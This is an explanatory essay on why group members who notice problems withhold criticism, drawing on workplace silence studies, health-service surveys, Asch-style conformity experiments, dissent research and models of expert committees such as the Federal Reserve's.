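# Why people with relevant knowledge withhold criticism in groups

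## What it means to withhold criticism, and how often it happens

People withhold criticism when they see something wrong in what their group is doing, or know a fact that counts against it, and keep quiet. This happens in offices, hospitals, committees and aircraft cockpits. Social psychologists and management researchers have studied it for more than half a century.

In one ordinary case, an employee at a financial services firm watched it push out a colleague for reasons that nobody around him could understand. He had a strong working relationship with the colleague's bosses and thought he had a moral duty to say something to them, but he expected them to fire him or think less of him if he did. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) quotes him as saying, "in the end, I did nothing." His silence gave the bosses no sign that he objected.

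### From noticing to leaving

This man could keep quiet only after he had noticed what was going on and judged it to be wrong. Had he spoken, the bosses might have listened or brushed him off, and he might then have stayed at the firm or left. More generally, a person notices something, judges it to be a problem, voices it, gets a hearing, and then stays in the group or leaves, and this process can stop at any step.

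In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) point out that people must perceive a danger and recognise that someone has to deal with it before they raise it. Researchers have paid these early steps little attention. Of the 256 influences on speaking up that the review collected from 48 articles on preventing physical harm, only 17 concerned the hazard itself, such as how severe it was or whether the person had noticed it. Nearly all the rest concerned the individual, the group or the organisation.

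The man in the financial firm had a criticism but did not voice it. Others in the same set of interviews did speak up. One, who worked in information systems, raised a concern about some policies, and his superiors told him to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He needed the job, so he dropped the matter and became, in his own words, a "yes man". In a hospital, dismissing concerns can be fatal. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) cites the death of Elaine Bromiley, a patient whose medical team dismissed concerns about her difficult airway.

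Such a rejection can also make people more hesitant to speak up later. An employee of a not-for-profit organisation told Milliken and colleagues that when he proposed some new ideas at a meeting, the senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy, and unkind emails followed. He now thinks twice before he says anything.

Some people who withhold criticism leave instead. The economist Albert Hirschman made the link between speaking up and leaving famous in 1970 with his account of exit, voice and loyalty as responses to an organisation's decline. One interviewee recalled that at an internet consulting firm, everybody knew about a problem, nobody spoke up, and "a lot of people quit." They had not thought that speaking up would make a difference.

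All these failures look much alike to the person in charge. Suppose a project lead ends a meeting by asking whether anyone has a problem with the launch date, and nobody answers. One engineer never opened the test results. Another looked at them and thought they were normal. A third thinks the date is impossible but doesn't want to be the one to say so. A fourth raised the problem last month and got a sharp reply. A fifth, who would have objected most strongly, resigned in the spring. The lead hears no objection from any of them, but the remedies differ. Clearer test reports might help the first engineer and would do nothing for the third.

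Many people stay quiet because they have nothing to say, so Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008), in *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues*, use the word "silence" only for a conscious decision to hold back something that seems important.

### Voice, silence and influence

Voice here means telling others in the group about a concern, error or doubt. Much of the management literature uses the word more narrowly. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, covers upward voice, which is directed at someone in a higher position, and Morrison's (2022) review of 158 papers also excludes remarks that reach only peers. The wider sense is better for studying groups, since a committee member who doubts a plan may have no superior in the room.

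*Psychological Safety at Work* (Batts, 2026), a short piece for managers, uses two invented meetings to illustrate voice and silence. In the first, a junior analyst voices a concern that a proposed deadline doesn't account for a third-quarter delay. The second shows silence, which means having a concern and not voicing it. Several people privately doubt a project timeline on technical grounds, but nobody wants to be the naysayer, and the plan goes through unchanged.

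It matters why the people in the second meeting go along. Normative influence is going along with others to avoid their disapproval, without being persuaded. A woman at an investment bank described it when she told Milliken and colleagues that in a firm built on consensus, a person's power depends on whether others find her agreeable and easy to work with. Informational influence is going along with others because one takes their view as evidence. For example, an engineer may think a deadline is too tight, see six experienced colleagues accept it, and conclude that she has probably misjudged the work. Her reasoning may be sound, since six experienced people often know better.

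A person who stays quiet because of normative influence still has the doubt privately and could report it to an interviewer years later. Informational influence may weaken or remove the doubt itself. Once the engineer believes that the deadline is fine, she has no concern to withhold, so by the definition above she is no longer silent. The group still loses her criticism, and a survey about withheld concerns will miss it.

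Psychological safety is a shared belief that members will not face punishment or humiliation for speaking up. Amy Edmondson's work on hospital and company teams made the idea prominent in research. The term describes groups more than individuals, because a person may speak up out of boldness or keep quiet out of shyness however safe the team feels. The Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* (2025) presents it as an environment in which each person expects a fair and compassionate response to speaking up. When Batts's analyst objects, the team lead asks to see her data and shows no irritation, and everyone watching learns something about how objectors are treated. Psychological safety concerns only what happens to the speaker, so a team can be sure that nobody will be harmed for complaining and equally sure that complaining will change nothing.

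### Silence as a habit of organisations

Most research on silence at work goes back to a theory that Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken published in 2000. They wanted to explain why whole workforces keep quiet about widely known problems, a pattern they named organizational silence. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, traces the pattern to managers. Many managers fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. These managers seldom ask for opinions and get annoyed at bad news.

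Employees then talk among themselves and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. They can easily overestimate the risk. When someone dissents and soon afterwards fails to get a promotion, office gossip links the two events whether or not they are related. Staff who feel shut out become less committed, which confirms what managers already thought of them. Senior managers may mistake the silence for consensus and success.

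Morrison and Milliken offer only a little evidence for this theory. In a magazine survey of 845 line managers, 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The other evidence came from interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin later reported in full.

Those interviews were with 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students at one large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23 percent said they were not, and the rest could speak only to certain people or on certain subjects. They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35 percent)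 and pay (27.5 percent).

Asked why they kept silent, 30 percent said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Almost as many feared damaging relationships they relied on for information or help. A quarter thought that speaking would change nothing, 22.5 percent feared retaliation, and 20 percent did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. Fear of dismissal ranked lower. Milliken and colleagues explain that a bad label can make a job very hard to do without any formal punishment, because colleagues stop trusting the person, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating. Nearly a third of the interviewees also attributed their silence to their own inexperience or low rank.

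Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it. If they were right, several employees knew about most of these issues, but the people one level up who could act on them had not been told.

The 85 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously because the sample is small and its members volunteered for a study they had been told was about when people speak to those above them. More importantly, the question covered respondents' entire time in a job they had held for four years on average, so someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would count among the 34. The interviews show that withholding concerns is a common experience, but they don't show what share of concerns people withhold.

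### Larger surveys

The Institute of Business Ethics (2024), in *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, comes closer to giving a rate. The institute, a British body that promotes ethical standards in business, surveyed 12,000 employees in 16 countries. A quarter of them had become aware in the past year of conduct that broke the law or their organisation's ethical standards. Of these, 64 percent raised it and about one in three did not, which is roughly 9 percent of all the employees surveyed. Fear for one's job and doubt that the organisation would act were equally common deterrents, at 34 percent each. The fear had some basis, since 46 percent of those who spoke up said they had suffered some disadvantage or retaliation.

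Employees under 35 were the most likely to raise misconduct (70 percent, against 54 percent of those aged 55 and over), although they also reported the most retaliation. In the interviews, by contrast, people attributed their silence to being young or new. Both findings may be right, since reporting a clear breach of the rules is different from telling a director that the research process is flawed.

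The NHS Staff Survey (2026) received 766,285 responses from health workers in England in autumn 2025. About 71 percent said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. Sixty percent felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only 48 percent were confident that their organisation would address such a concern. All three figures were five-year lows.

These answers describe how staff feel, and a nurse who feels safe may still say nothing. Two other questions in the same survey come closer to measuring behaviour. Of staff who had experienced physical violence at work, 75 percent said that they or a colleague had reported it, compared with 55 percent for harassment, bullying or abuse. These incidents are easier to recognise than a questionable dose or budget, because the victims knew that something had happened to them.

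In their 2021 article, Noort and colleagues estimate that people raise approximately 44 percent of their safety concerns. The figure comes from their earlier review and is the average, weighted by study size, of measures from 24 studies of how much people spoke up. Many of the studies used rating scales instead of counts, so Noort and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages by dividing the distance from the bottom of the scale by the scale's length. A score of 4.5 on a five-point scale became (4.5 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 87.5 percent. By the same rule, someone who ticks the middle box counts as voicing 50 percent of their concerns, regardless of how many they actually voice.

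So the 44 percent is best read as a score near the middle of the scale, not as the share of concerns that reached a colleague. The studies also come overwhelmingly from health care, and half of them from the United States. The 2023 review *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System* found that researchers had defined and measured "speaking up" in many ways, so an average across studies mixes different things.

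### Concerns that nobody counts

Nearly all these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to say about themselves. Noort and colleagues found that 40 of the 50 studies in their review relied on people's own after-the-fact reports of whether they spoke up. They suspect that people exaggerate in these reports. Speaking up to prevent harm is a moral obligation, and people like to appear to meet it even in an anonymous survey. Memory may instead lead people to understate how often they speak up, if a silence they regretted stays in mind longer than a dozen small remarks that everyone accepted. It is hard to say which error is larger.

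A worse problem is that surveys and interviews miss some cases entirely. A nurse who never saw a wrong dose, or who saw it, assumed that the doctor had a reason, and forgot it by the end of the shift, would truthfully report never having held back a concern. Surveys of current staff also leave out people who kept quiet and then resigned, and Milliken and colleagues asked interviewees only about their present employer. Surveys of withheld concerns therefore cannot measure how many problems pass without comment when someone in the group was in a position to notice them, and the true number is probably well above what the surveys suggest.

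Experimenters can partly separate withholding criticism from failing to notice a problem by controlling what each person knows. In the line-judgment experiments of the 1950s, the right answer was easy to see, so participants who gave a wrong one had probably noticed the right one. Evidence from experiments, workplaces and cockpits points to four main reasons why people who notice a problem may still say nothing: pressure to agree with the majority, the personal consequences of being wrong, deference to people who seem to know more, and mistaking everyone else's silence for agreement.

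## Pressure to agree with the majority

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, designed the line-judgment experiments because he distrusted earlier research. In those studies, students had changed their stated opinions after hearing what experts or a large group of their peers thought, and many psychologists concluded that people were easy to sway. Asch suspected that some of the students were only giving the answers they thought a good subject should give. So he chose a question with an obvious right answer, which meant that anyone who sided with the group would have to contradict what they saw.

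### The line experiments

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes an experiment in which a group of male students sat in a classroom and looked at 18 pairs of cards. In each pair, one card showed a single vertical line. The other showed three lines of different lengths, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was as long as the single line. For each pair, the students called out the number of the matching line, one after another.

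Only one of the students was a real participant. The seven to nine others were confederates, whom Asch had told in advance what to answer. The participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before his turn. The confederates answered correctly on six of the 18 rounds, including the first two, so nothing seemed odd at the start. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer. Their mistakes were large. On the first critical trial they matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches, and later they matched an 8-inch line with one of 6¼ inches. Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly, not to argue, and not to look at the participant or act surprised when he disagreed.

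Asch checked that the task was easy by having 37 students write down their answers without hearing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical trials, and the group's error rate was 0.7 percent. When a unanimous majority disagreed with them, 123 other participants gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of the critical trials.

Participants varied widely in how often they went along with the majority. Twenty-nine never did. Thirty-five did on at least eight of the twelve trials, and six of those did every time. Most people settled early into either agreeing or holding out. More than half of those who ever gave in had done so by the second critical trial, and very few who held out at first weakened later. Asch could not tell whether people stayed on the same course because of a lasting trait or because they wanted to be consistent with their first public answers.

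In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), Asch reported that a single opponent made almost no difference to participants' answers. Participants answered wrongly 13.6 percent of the time against a majority of two and 31.8 percent against a majority of three. Larger majorities, up to fifteen people, added little. Asch also made the majority's mistakes bigger, hoping to reach a point where everyone would reject them, but he never found one. Some participants still went along when the lines differed by seven inches.

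### Fitting in, or believing the others

Asch interviewed every participant afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had decided that they must be wrong because everyone else agreed. One of them, who had gone along eight times, asked whether he had fouled up the experiment by sometimes giving the right answer. Others saw the right answer but hid it so as not to stand out. Many suspected that the rest were copying the first speaker, which is how an information cascade starts, but followed anyway.

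One student gave both kinds of reason. He said he had figured that he was probably wrong, and that he also "didn't want particularly to make a fool of [himself]".

The interviews are weak evidence of why participants yielded, however. Asch asked 58 participants how often they had answered against their own first choice, and nearly all of those who had yielded gave too low a number, by four trials on average. People who were that reluctant to admit what they had done may not have been candid about their reasons.

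An experiment can separate the motives better by removing one of them. Deutsch and Gerard introduced the terms "normative" and "informational" social influence for this purpose in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They reasoned that people who go along with the majority to avoid disapproval should do so less when nobody can tell who gave which answer. Anonymity should make no difference to people who go along because they take the others' answers as evidence.

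Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students at New York University a version of Asch's task with three confederates and 24 critical judgments, half of them made from memory a few seconds after the lines had disappeared. Some students sat face to face with the confederates, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while a panel of lights, secretly controlled by an accomplice, appeared to show the other people's choices. The experimenters told some of the students behind partitions that their group was one of twenty teams, and that each member of the five most accurate teams would win a pair of Broadway tickets. In some conditions, students wrote down each answer before learning anyone else's.

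| Situation | Average wrong answers out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a team prize | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing own answer on a sheet of paper | 1.67 |
| Anonymous, after writing own answer on a sheet of paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, after writing own answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |

People made only about a sixth fewer errors when they answered anonymously behind partitions. They still made far more than people judging alone, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that some of them were treating the others' answers as evidence. Questionnaires showed that many participants had not realised that the others couldn't identify them, so fear of disapproval probably also caused some of the remaining errors, which averaged 5.92 per person.

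The team prize more than doubled the errors, even though it rewarded accuracy and every wrong answer hurt the team. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to normative influence, since the prize didn't make the other students' eyesight more reliable. Seven of the fifteen people in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the group, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. It's also possible that people thought three people were more likely to be right than one, and deferred to them more when a mistake would deprive the whole team of theatre tickets. But that doesn't explain the talk of obligation, so Deutsch and Gerard are probably right about at least part of the effect, which suggests that team spirit can make people less willing to speak freely.

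Writing an answer down first had the largest effect. Errors fell by about three quarters, even though the sheets carried no names and the students threw them away. An erasable pad helped less, perhaps because the paper felt more like a public record. Writing an answer down gives a person a position to be consistent with before the pressure starts, though it adds no information about the lines. Similarly, several participants in Asch's earlier interviews said that they had made up their minds before the first person spoke and then stuck to their answer.

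It is unclear how much of the pressure comes from fear of disapproval. Asch also ran a version in which the participant wrote his answers privately while the confederates spoke aloud, and errors fell sharply. But Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's task and found no significant difference in conformity between those where the majority would learn the participant's answer and those where it would not, although Bond and Smith had expected one. Only 14 of the experiments hid the answers, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

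Whether people have been convinced by the majority or are only going along with it matters in practice, because anonymous channels such as suggestion boxes only help people who still have doubts to report.

### How well the result has held up

Bond and Smith analyzed 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants in total. On average, participants gave wrong answers on 29 percent of critical trials, and the results of individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Experiments that used Asch's own lines and live confederates averaged 25 percent, below the 36.8 percent Asch found.

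Some of that gap reflects change over time. In the American studies, conformity had declined since the 1950s. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce the effect with British students around 1980 and called Asch's study "a child of its time". Bond and Smith also found more conformity in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or group above their own, than in individualist ones. Conformity was higher among women than among men, and lower when the majority belonged to a group the participant did not identify with. Bond and Smith could not tell from their data whether the pressure stops growing after three opponents, as Asch thought, because a model in which it levels off and one in which it keeps rising fitted about equally well.

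The effect has persisted. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications in the social sciences, lists two recent attempts to repeat the 1956 study and records both as successful. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ušto and colleagues found in 2019 that participants followed the majority on 35.4 percent of critical trials. In Switzerland, Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and put each in a room with five confederates for ten line judgments, six of them critical. Participants who received only a flat fee gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time.

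Franzen and Mader paid the other half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, in addition to the flat fee of 20 francs. This group's error rate was 25 percent. So some of the people who gave wrong answers without the bonus would have given the right ones for a franc, which suggests that they could see the right answer all along. The study cannot show the effect of much larger rewards, which might backfire when the question is hard. In an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, a chance of winning $20 roughly halved conformity on easy questions but raised it on difficult ones. This makes sense if people treat a majority as evidence, because someone who badly wants the right answer and cannot work it out alone then has good reason to copy the others.

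The same participants then answered yes or no to five political questions, such as whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. On each question, the confederates all said yes to some participants and all said no to the rest. When the confederates favoured more power for unions, 72 percent of participants also favoured it. When the confederates opposed it, 29 percent of participants favoured it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions.

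Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 percent and note that it is close to the line result. But the 33 percent in the line result is the share of answers that were wrong because a majority was wrong, while the 38 points are the difference between people pushed one way and people pushed the other. Everyone heard a majority before answering, so the experiment cannot show how far either group moved from what it would have said alone. If both moved equally, each shifted by about 19 points. That is still a large shift on questions about how the country should be run, although many of the students may never have thought much about them.

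### Most of the answers were correct

Asch's critics object less to his data than to later accounts of them. Participants gave wrong answers 37 percent of the time, but they answered correctly the other 63 percent, against a unanimous group. Asch himself wrote that independent answers outnumbered the others, and he warned readers against drawing too pessimistic a conclusion.

Textbooks have mostly emphasized how often participants conformed. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researcher Griggs checked 20 textbooks and found that 14 reported the smaller share of answers, those that followed the majority, while only one reported the larger share that defied it. Sixteen mentioned that about three quarters of the participants gave in at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent defied the majority at least once.

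The neglected 95 percent, the share of participants who called out the right number at least once, matters to a group that wants to hear about its mistakes. Each of those participants told everyone in the room that he saw something different. Real groups often give people fewer chances to do so. If a committee votes on a plan only once, the rate per trial is a better guide to whether a doubter will speak up.

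In *A Nonconformist Account of the Asch Experiments* (2006), Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer disputed that agreeing with the majority was a failure. In their view, a participant was obliged to say what he saw, but also to take the others seriously and keep some common ground with them. Disagreeing every time would have implied that he thought eight apparently normal people were incompetent. By disagreeing on most trials and agreeing on a few, he could make his own view clear and still show them some respect, so his agreement might have been an act of tact or trust.

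The pattern of answers gives Hodges and Geyer's account some support. Of the 123 participants, 88 agreed with the majority on some critical trials and disagreed with it on others. The interviews fit the account less well. Many of those who yielded said they had felt foolish or defective, and afterwards they played down what they had done. Someone who had gone along out of courtesy would have had little reason to be ashamed. Tact also doesn't explain why people kept agreeing from behind Deutsch and Gerard's partitions, although trust might. The account is probably a better fit for the people who agreed two or three times than for the 35 who agreed eight times or more.

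The group loses a colleague's doubt whether the colleague withholds it out of tact or fear. But a tactful colleague may need only a polite way to raise the objection, such as asking how the others arrived at their answer, which Asch's procedure did not allow.

### What a line task cannot show

Everyone in Asch's classroom was looking at the same cards, so the participant had no special knowledge and could not explain why eight other people would see the lines differently. At work, the person with a criticism has often seen something the others have not. If an engineer has read a test report that nobody else at the meeting has opened, the others' confidence in the launch date is weak evidence that the report is wrong. She has less reason to doubt herself than Asch's participants had, but just as much reason to worry about being the only one who objects.

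Asch's participants had to call out a number, so they could hide a disagreement only by saying something false in front of other people. Committee members can hide one by staying silent, which is much easier. For this reason alone, one would expect ordinary groups to lose more than the 37 percent of objections lost in the experiment.

Other differences point the opposite way. The confederates followed a script, and no answer the participant gave could have changed their minds or prevented any harm. A nurse who questions a dose may save a patient, which is a strong reason to speak. The confederates were also the participant's peers, with no power over his career, whereas people who hold back at work often worry about a boss. No one can calculate the net effect of these differences. Asch's figure shows how strong the pressure from a unanimous group can be when nothing else is at stake, but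 it is a poor estimate of how often people withhold criticism.

### One ally

The most useful finding for anyone trying to weaken this pressure is that one ally is enough to reduce it. Asch gave some participants a partner who answered correctly throughout, either a confederate or a second real participant, and they made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards the partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence. A manager who asks people whether someone else's earlier objection helped them speak up may get the same denial.

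The partner might have helped because he was right or because he disagreed with the others. To find out, Asch brought in dissenters who were also wrong. In one version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a wrong line closer to the correct length. The participants' errors fell by about a third, and many of the remaining errors followed the dissenter's milder mistake. In the other version, the dissenter's line was further from the correct length than the majority's. Errors then fell to 9 percent, about as low as with a partner who was right.

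The extreme dissenter could not have persuaded anyone that his own line was the correct one, but with him there, a participant who disagreed with the majority no longer stood alone against everybody else. Participants may have seen that a person could disagree without anything bad happening, or they may have concluded that people in the room could misjudge a line, which would make the majority's answer weaker evidence. Either way, an objection can help other doubters to speak even when it is mistaken.

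The help does not last if the ally changes sides. In another variant, the partner gave correct answers for six trials, and 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent while he did. When he then joined the majority, errors immediately rose to roughly the level of people who had never had a partner.

To test whether a partner's switch to the majority's side had itself caused the rise in errors, Asch repeated the experiment with a partner who left the room instead. The experimenter had announced beforehand that this partner had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after he left, but by less than when a partner switched sides. His earlier answers still had some influence, presumably because he had never taken them back. An objector who publicly gives way may therefore make things worse for the remaining doubters than one who leaves.

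### Dissent on assignment

Many organisations try to get the benefits of dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers. Asch's experiments provide little evidence on whether this works, because participants believed that his dissenters, who were actors, really saw the lines differently.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member argued for the same view because the experimenters had assigned the role. The experimenters tried three versions of the assigned role, and the groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than the groups with any of them. In a companion paper from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth's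 team found that listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held.

A likely reason is that an assigned objection is easy to dismiss. Everyone knows the devil's advocate would have objected whatever he believed, so his objection is no evidence that anyone has a real doubt. People may also take a sincere dissenter more seriously because he risks some of his standing by objecting, which the devil's advocate does not.

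Nemeth measured the quality of people's thinking, not whether silent doubters started to speak, so her results don't rule out that a devil's advocate might encourage them to. A devil's advocate who gets a courteous hearing at least shows a nervous colleague that the chair will tolerate criticism of the plan, but the role is a weak substitute for asking the people who actually have doubts.

### Voicing a concern without holding out

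Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, thinks the main lesson of Asch's experiments is that voicing a concern is different from disagreeing. In *On Expressing Your Concerns*, he argues that people who raise a point nobody has mentioned are not committing themselves to oppose the group at the end of the discussion. They can say what worries them, listen to the replies, and then accept the majority's view.

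Yudkowsky distinguishes concerns from disagreements because he thinks a lasting disagreement is a serious matter. He relies on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which says roughly that two rational people cannot go on disagreeing about a fact if they start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's conclusion and knows that the other knows theirs. So if a disagreement persists after everything is out in the open, someone is reasoning badly, and it could be the dissenter. Raising a concern doesn't imply this, because it gives the group facts it needs to reach a sound conclusion. Someone who respects the majority's judgment can therefore voice a doubt without arrogance. Asch's participants couldn't do this, because the number they called out served as both their evidence and their conclusion.

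Yudkowsky admits that in practice groups hardly notice the distinction. Once someone has voiced a concern, others see a person who broke the harmony, and that person can't undo it. Anyone who took the concern as an insult to their competence will probably hold the same grudge even if the speaker then agrees to go along with the group. Yudkowsky describes discussing a project with two people who had already planned it. Whenever he raised a possible problem, a fourth man, who had only come to give one of them a lift home, said something like "Don't worry, I'm sure we can handle it!" Nobody was hostile, but expressing doubt was rude when the polite response was reassurance. When everyone is polite in this way, people can end up in pluralistic ignorance, each hiding a doubt that the others share.

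Yudkowsky offers no data on the consequences for the first dissenter, but his description fits the employees who told Milliken and colleagues that they feared a label such as "troublemaker" more than dismissal. He also says the second person to speak may be the one who suffers, and he warns that nobody should expect thanks for pointing out an obvious problem.

Asch's partner experiments suggest why too few people volunteer to object first. The first objector takes most of the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the other doubters, who find it far easier to speak once somebody else has. Each doubter would therefore rather wait, and if they all wait, nobody speaks. Collecting everyone's written view before the discussion avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to go first. It also gives each person an answer of their own to stand by, which reduced conformity more than anonymity did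 in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

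## The private cost of being wrong

Someone who sees a possible flaw in a plan is rarely certain of it. Raising it benefits the whole group if she is right, but she alone looks foolish if she is wrong. She may therefore decide that speaking isn't worth it, even when no majority is pressing her to agree.

### A rule for one speaker

A simple rule describes her choice. Let p be the chance that her concern is right, b her own share of the benefit if it is, w what it costs her to be wrong, and c what it costs her to speak at all, right or wrong. She speaks if

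p × b > (1 − p) × w + c

For example, an engineer on a team of ten might think there is a 20 percent chance that a design has a serious fault. Catching the fault would be worth 1,000 to the team, shared equally, so her share, b, is 100. She would lose 5 by speaking and another 30 if she were wrong. By speaking, she expects to gain 0.2 × 100 = 20 and lose 0.8 × 30 + 5 = 29. She therefore says nothing, although her warning would be worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to the team on average.

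Speaking up would be worthwhile for her only if she were more than about 27 percent sure, because 100p exceeds 30(1 − p) + 5 only when p is above 35/130. If she weighed the whole team's benefit against the same costs, the threshold would be 35/1,030, or about 3.4 percent. When her confidence is between those two figures, the team would want to hear her concern, but she has good reason to keep it to herself.

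Changing the numbers one at a time gives an idea of what might help.

| Change to the example | How sure she must be before speaking pays |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Speaking costs nothing in itself (c = 0) | 23% |
| Being wrong costs nothing (w = 0) | 5% |
| She gets a personal bonus of 100 if she is right (b = 200) | 15% |
| Twenty people share the same benefit (b = 50) | 44% |

In this example, forgiving mistaken warnings does far more good than making warnings easier to give. A convenient reporting form reduces c, but she may still fear what people will think of her if the report turns out to be baseless.

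The 3.4 percent threshold seems too low for the team, because about 28 in 29 warnings at that level would be false alarms that colleagues would spend time checking. If each false alarm cost the team another 100, the team would want to hear only concerns with at least a 12 percent chance of being right, which is still less than half of what the engineer requires.

The rule also leaves out the chance that somebody else will speak. Suppose she is 40 percent sure, so that speaking would gain her 40 and lose her 23. If she thinks there is an even chance that somebody else will point out the fault, her warning gains her only 20, which is less than she would lose, so she waits. The rule also leaves out the option of quitting the team.

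Few people do this arithmetic, and these numbers are invented. But the rule separates quantities that researchers can study one by one, and it makes clear that a person acts on her belief about w, which may be wrong.

### Why disagreement can look like incompetence

Being wrong hurts experts largely by damaging their reputations. Outsiders often can't check whether a committee of doctors or economists reached the right decision, so they look for other signs of competence, such as whether the members agree. Competent people looking at the same question should tend to reach the same answer, while people who are guessing will often differ. Open disagreement therefore suggests that at least one member is guessing, and any member could be the one outsiders suspect.

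A small model makes the effect concrete. It simplifies one in Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*. Suppose that half of all advisers are good and always see the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and that the other half might as well toss a coin. Nobody knows which kind any adviser is, including the adviser. Now take 80 pairs of advisers:

- In 20 pairs both are good, and they always agree.
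- In 40 pairs one is good and one is guessing, so 20 pairs agree and 20 disagree.
- In 20 pairs both are guessing, so 10 pairs agree and 10 disagree.

In total, 50 pairs agree, and 60 of their 100 advisers are good. Thirty pairs disagree, and only 20 of their 60 advisers are good. An outsider who initially gave each adviser a 50 percent chance of being good should raise that to 60 percent after seeing a pair agree and lower it to 33 percent after seeing a pair disagree. Two advisers who disagree in private would therefore both like to agree in public, even though the only reason to consult a second adviser is that she might see something different.

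If outsiders understand this, they should give no weight to agreement when every committee presents a united front, and their estimate should go back to 50 percent. Members then gain nothing by hiding their differences, but they can't easily stop, because a pair that disagreed openly would still look worse than the rest.

In Swank and colleagues' version, three experts decide whether to change an interest rate, and all three begin sceptical about changing it. Outsiders see only the decision. If the committee changes the rate, outsiders infer that all three found strong reasons to and therefore agreed. If it leaves the rate alone, the three may have agreed or been split. When half of all experts are good, outsiders put the chance that a given member is good at 64 percent after a change and 46 percent after no change. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes vote for a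 change that the evidence doesn't justify. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) also conclude that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive and leads committees to show a united front.

In the best-known model of this kind, published in 1990 by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, managers choose investments one after another. Good managers receive similar information, so their bad luck tends to come at the same time. A manager who fails alone therefore looks less competent than one who fails alongside others and can blame bad luck. To protect himself, the second manager may copy the first and ignore his own information, even if he doesn't think the first manager's choice is better evidence.

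These conclusions depend on good experts agreeing with one another. In a field where two good experts might reasonably hold different information, disagreement is much weaker evidence about competence, so experts have less reason to hide it. Experts who know their own ability may also behave differently. In some models, a weak expert who knows he is weak takes unusual positions to seem clever. People unsure of their own ability are the most likely to conform, and they are often the newest members of a group.

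There is less direct evidence that experts plan any of this. In a laboratory test, Renes and Visser (2018) found only limited evidence that people consciously form united fronts. But expert groups do sometimes weigh unity against candour. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) traces how worries about credibility and authority affected scientists who had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, as they chose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting how much they disagreed. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty suggests that experts may hide their differences partly to protect their standing as experts.

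### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best test of these models outside the laboratory comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Its nineteen members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, including the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks. All nineteen discuss policy about eight times a year, but only twelve have a vote at any one time.

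*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compares what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Voting members disagreed aloud with his proposed interest rate 11.8 percent of the time, but only 7.5 percent of votes were dissents. (The original article put voters' spoken disagreement at 28 percent, which Meade later corrected.) Meade suggests that members may have let small disagreements go when voting, thought that many dissents would weaken the institution, or wanted to support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress.

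Members without a vote disagreed aloud more often, 19.3 percent of the time. The gap may partly reflect their opinions, since every non-voter was a regional president and presidents generally wanted higher interest rates than governors did. It therefore doesn't by itself show that people speak more freely when their vote isn't on record.

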